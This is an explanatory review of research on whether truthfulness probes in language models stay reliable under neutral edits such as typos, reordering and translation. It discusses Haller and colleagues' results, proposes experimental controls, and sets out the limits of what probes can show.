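The largest test of neutral edits on truthfulness probes is that of Haller and colleagues, who trained more than 2,000 probes and concluded that the model's knowledge itself is brittle. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using three methods:

- **Linear probe:** a logistic regression on the hidden state at a statement's last token.
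- **Non-linear probe:** a small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, trained on the same hidden state.
- **P(True):** the model reads six worked examples and then chooses whether a statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is p_A / (p_A + p_B).

The statements came from four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. MMLU and OpenBookQA contain exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For the last three, the researchers paired each question with one of its possible answers, right or wrong.

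They then edited the statements by adding one to five typing errors, inserting a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French or Spanish. They also negated statements, which is not a neutral edit because it turns a true statement into a false one.

Their measure of unfamiliarity was perplexity, which for a text of N tokens u_1, …, u_N is

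PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_(i−1)))

Perplexity measures familiarity only indirectly, so it was checked against OLMo's public training data. Statements whose six-token sequences appeared more often in the data tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

Haller and colleagues calculated the AUC for separating true statements from false ones in each version of a dataset, then fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity. The table gives the slopes for the True-False dataset. A more negative slope means that AUC falls faster as perplexity rises.

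| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

In most models, separation got worse as perplexity increased. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on this dataset. Its non-linear probe also declined on the other three datasets, most steeply on MMLU, with a slope of −1.76.

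Slopes are easier to compare within a row than between models because all three methods in a row use the same statements and perplexities. Larger models tend to give text lower perplexity, so the same loss of AUC can occur over a narrower range of perplexities and produce a steeper slope.

#### Evidence that the model changes too

In the two smaller Llama models in the table, P(True), which reflects the model's own judgements, fell at least as fast as the probes. This is evidence against the explanation that the edits damage only the probes and leave the information in the model intact. Retraining the probes on the edited statements also rules out an outdated threshold as the cause.

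The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama support the rival reading more strongly. Its probes declined about three to four times as fast as the model's own judgements, measured by P(True), and the gap was at least as large on MMLU. One possible reason is that this model's hidden states contain 8,192 numbers, twice as many as in the 8-billion-parameter model. A probe with more inputs needs more training statements, but the datasets were no larger.

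The flat slopes for Gemma are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues rank Gemma 3 4B as the most robust model, but its linear probe has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. The edits may not have affected the probe, or the probe may never have learned to separate the statements. The researchers left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes for the same reason, since its AUC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall.

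That problem also affects the comparison of topics. Electrical engineering and virology look robust for Llama 3.1 8B, with slopes of −0.20 and −0.05, but their AUCs started at only 0.64 and 0.59. Marketing is a more convincing case of robust knowledge, because its AUC started at 0.91 and its slope was a moderate −0.79. High-school world history started at 0.83 but had a steeper slope of −2.04.

#### What the experiment leaves open

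Haller and colleagues did not record whether each answer changed after the edit. They repeated the analysis on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, and the decline was at least as steep (with the non-linear probe, −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions). But they selected these questions using the unedited text, so the model may have answered some of them incorrectly after the edit. In those cases, a change in the probe's output would be appropriate.

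P(True) doesn't fill this gap, because judging a statement is a different task from answering a question. It can also disagree with activation probes. Probes trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as before, but P(True) got worse. The hidden states still contained the distinction, but the model used it less well when asked directly.

Some of the edits may also have changed whether the statements were true. A random typo can turn a correct date into a wrong one, and even a model with perfectly robust knowledge should then classify the statement differently. Checking which edited statements kept their original truth values would show how much this contributed to the decline.

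The results also depend on where the researchers read the hidden state. They chose the best layer using unedited statements, kept that layer for the edited ones, and always read the last token. If an edit moved the useful information to another layer or position, their probes would have missed it. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that a small edit can disturb a probe that reads a single position while the model's response stays much the same.

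Unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, doesn't fully explain the losses in AUC either. Translation hardly raised perplexity, but it lowered AUC more than that small rise would predict. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) translated the query put to the model and found that losses can depend on the language and the model. Probe scores for Gemma 2 averaged 12.5 points lower in Spanish and Italian than in English and Chinese, while scores for Llama 3.1 fell only in Italian, by 6.7 points.

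Another explanation is that truthfulness probes measure something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (2026) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. When a model gave a false answer because of a misleading association, its hidden states largely overlapped with those for correct answers. If an edited statement no longer triggers recall, a probe could fail to classify it as true even though the model still stores the knowledge.

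The results therefore support a narrower claim than the title *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. In most of the models, unfamiliar wording makes truth harder to read from the last token, and it often also makes the model's own judgements worse. The questions where the model's answer stays the same help show whether the stored knowledge is brittle. If the newly trained probes still fail on those questions, the problem lies in the readout or in the place where it reads.

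### Controls for a sound test

An edit can affect a readout through position, length, the added tokens or the unfamiliarity of the text. Each control in the table rules out one of these explanations or checks how the readout was fitted and placed. The researcher should also record the model's prediction for every control.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
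| Index shift alone | Adds the same number to every position number | Position numbers as the cause, if the readout doesn't change |
| Length-matched filler | Compares the edit with filler of the same length in the same place | Greater length or distance as the whole cause |
| Several filler types | Uses dots, counts and ordinary words in turn | A reaction to one particular token or sequence |
| Perplexity matching | Compares edited text with unedited text of equal perplexity | General unfamiliarity |
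| Different formats | Fits the readout on one format and tests it on another | A readout that has learned the format |
| Several positions | Reads at the end of the question, in the filler and at the answer slot | Damage at one position, or information that has moved |

In a model with rotary embeddings, an index shift changes the hidden states only through rounding errors. The readout's flip rate after the shift is therefore a baseline for how often rounding alone pushes a score across its threshold. If a comma flips 2% of readouts and an index shift flips 1.8%, the comma itself explains few of the flips. In a model with absolute position embeddings, an index shift may also change the prediction, so the test needs all four combinations of whether the prediction changes and whether the readout flips.

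Deletions need a length control as much as insertions do. Rubin and colleagues found that removing the numbered sentence labels made probes fitted on one text format less accurate. They point out that this also shortened the input, so the result can't isolate the effect of the numbering. Replacing each label with an uninformative string with as many tokens would preserve the length, but the new string could have its own effects, so a test should use several kinds of filler.

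Two texts can have the same perplexity even if only one contains a surprising token. Suppose each token in a ten-token sentence has a negative log-probability of 2, which gives a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. If a typing error raises one token's value to 7, the average rises to 2.5 and the perplexity to about 12.2. A sentence in which every token has a value of 2.5 has the same perplexity. These two sentences are a poor match if the probe reads at or just after the error, so the comparison would be fairer if they were also matched on negative log-probability near the readout position.

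Training a new probe on edited text tests whether the information is still present in a readable form. A *frozen* probe, fit once and left unchanged, tests whether the original readout still works on new text. Frozen-probe results vary widely. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty direction" fitted on the original wording of TruthfulQA questions had an AUC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five model architectures.

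By contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a loss of only 7.2% when a probe of correctness in Qwen2-7B moved from original answers to paraphrased answers on new questions. These paraphrases only added a phrase such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put" before the answer. The other study changed words and sentence structure, and translated questions into another language and back. A probe may therefore be robust to one kind of format change but not another, so a report of robustness should list the changes tested.

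Testing a probe at more positions makes it more likely to find something by chance. If a researcher tests 20 positions at a 5% significance threshold, one will pass on average even if none contains the information. Repeating the search for the best position with shuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by chance. Choosing the position on one set of data and testing it on another also solves this problem.

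### What passing every control leaves open

Neutral edits keep the meaning of a prompt fixed, so any readout that depends only on meaning will pass the test. Suppose a probe meant to detect truth actually detects whether a statement is about Europe. Adding dots or changing the punctuation in "The capital of France is Paris" won't change its result, so the probe will look robust. To expose the error, researchers need edits that change whether the statement is true without changing its subject, such as replacing "Paris" with "Lyon".

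A readout can also score related statements consistently without measuring knowledge. *Contrast-consistent search* looks for a direction in the hidden states whose scores for a statement and its negation behave like probabilities that sum to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy this condition, not just knowledge. In its experiments, such methods found whichever feature was most prominent.

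The controls also can't show that the model uses the information the readout finds. The readout and the model's answer can change together because both depend on the same earlier computation. In the four-outcome table, a probe that reads a by-product of the answer could have a tracking rate of 100%, yet removing that by-product might leave the answer unchanged. Only an intervention on the hidden state can test whether the model uses the information, and its effect needs to be compared with the effect of random changes of the same size.

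A readout that produces no false changes in a test may still produce some in use. If it produces none on 900 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its false-change rate is about 3/900, or 0.33%. At that rate, a million similar prompts would produce about 3,300 false changes. The limit doesn't apply to kinds of edits that weren't tested.

The result may also not hold for another model, even one that gives similar answers. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and measured how each deletion changed the models' preferences. Between pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for the original preferences and 0.45 for the changes. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text, so researchers need to repeat the test on each model whose hidden states they want to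 read.
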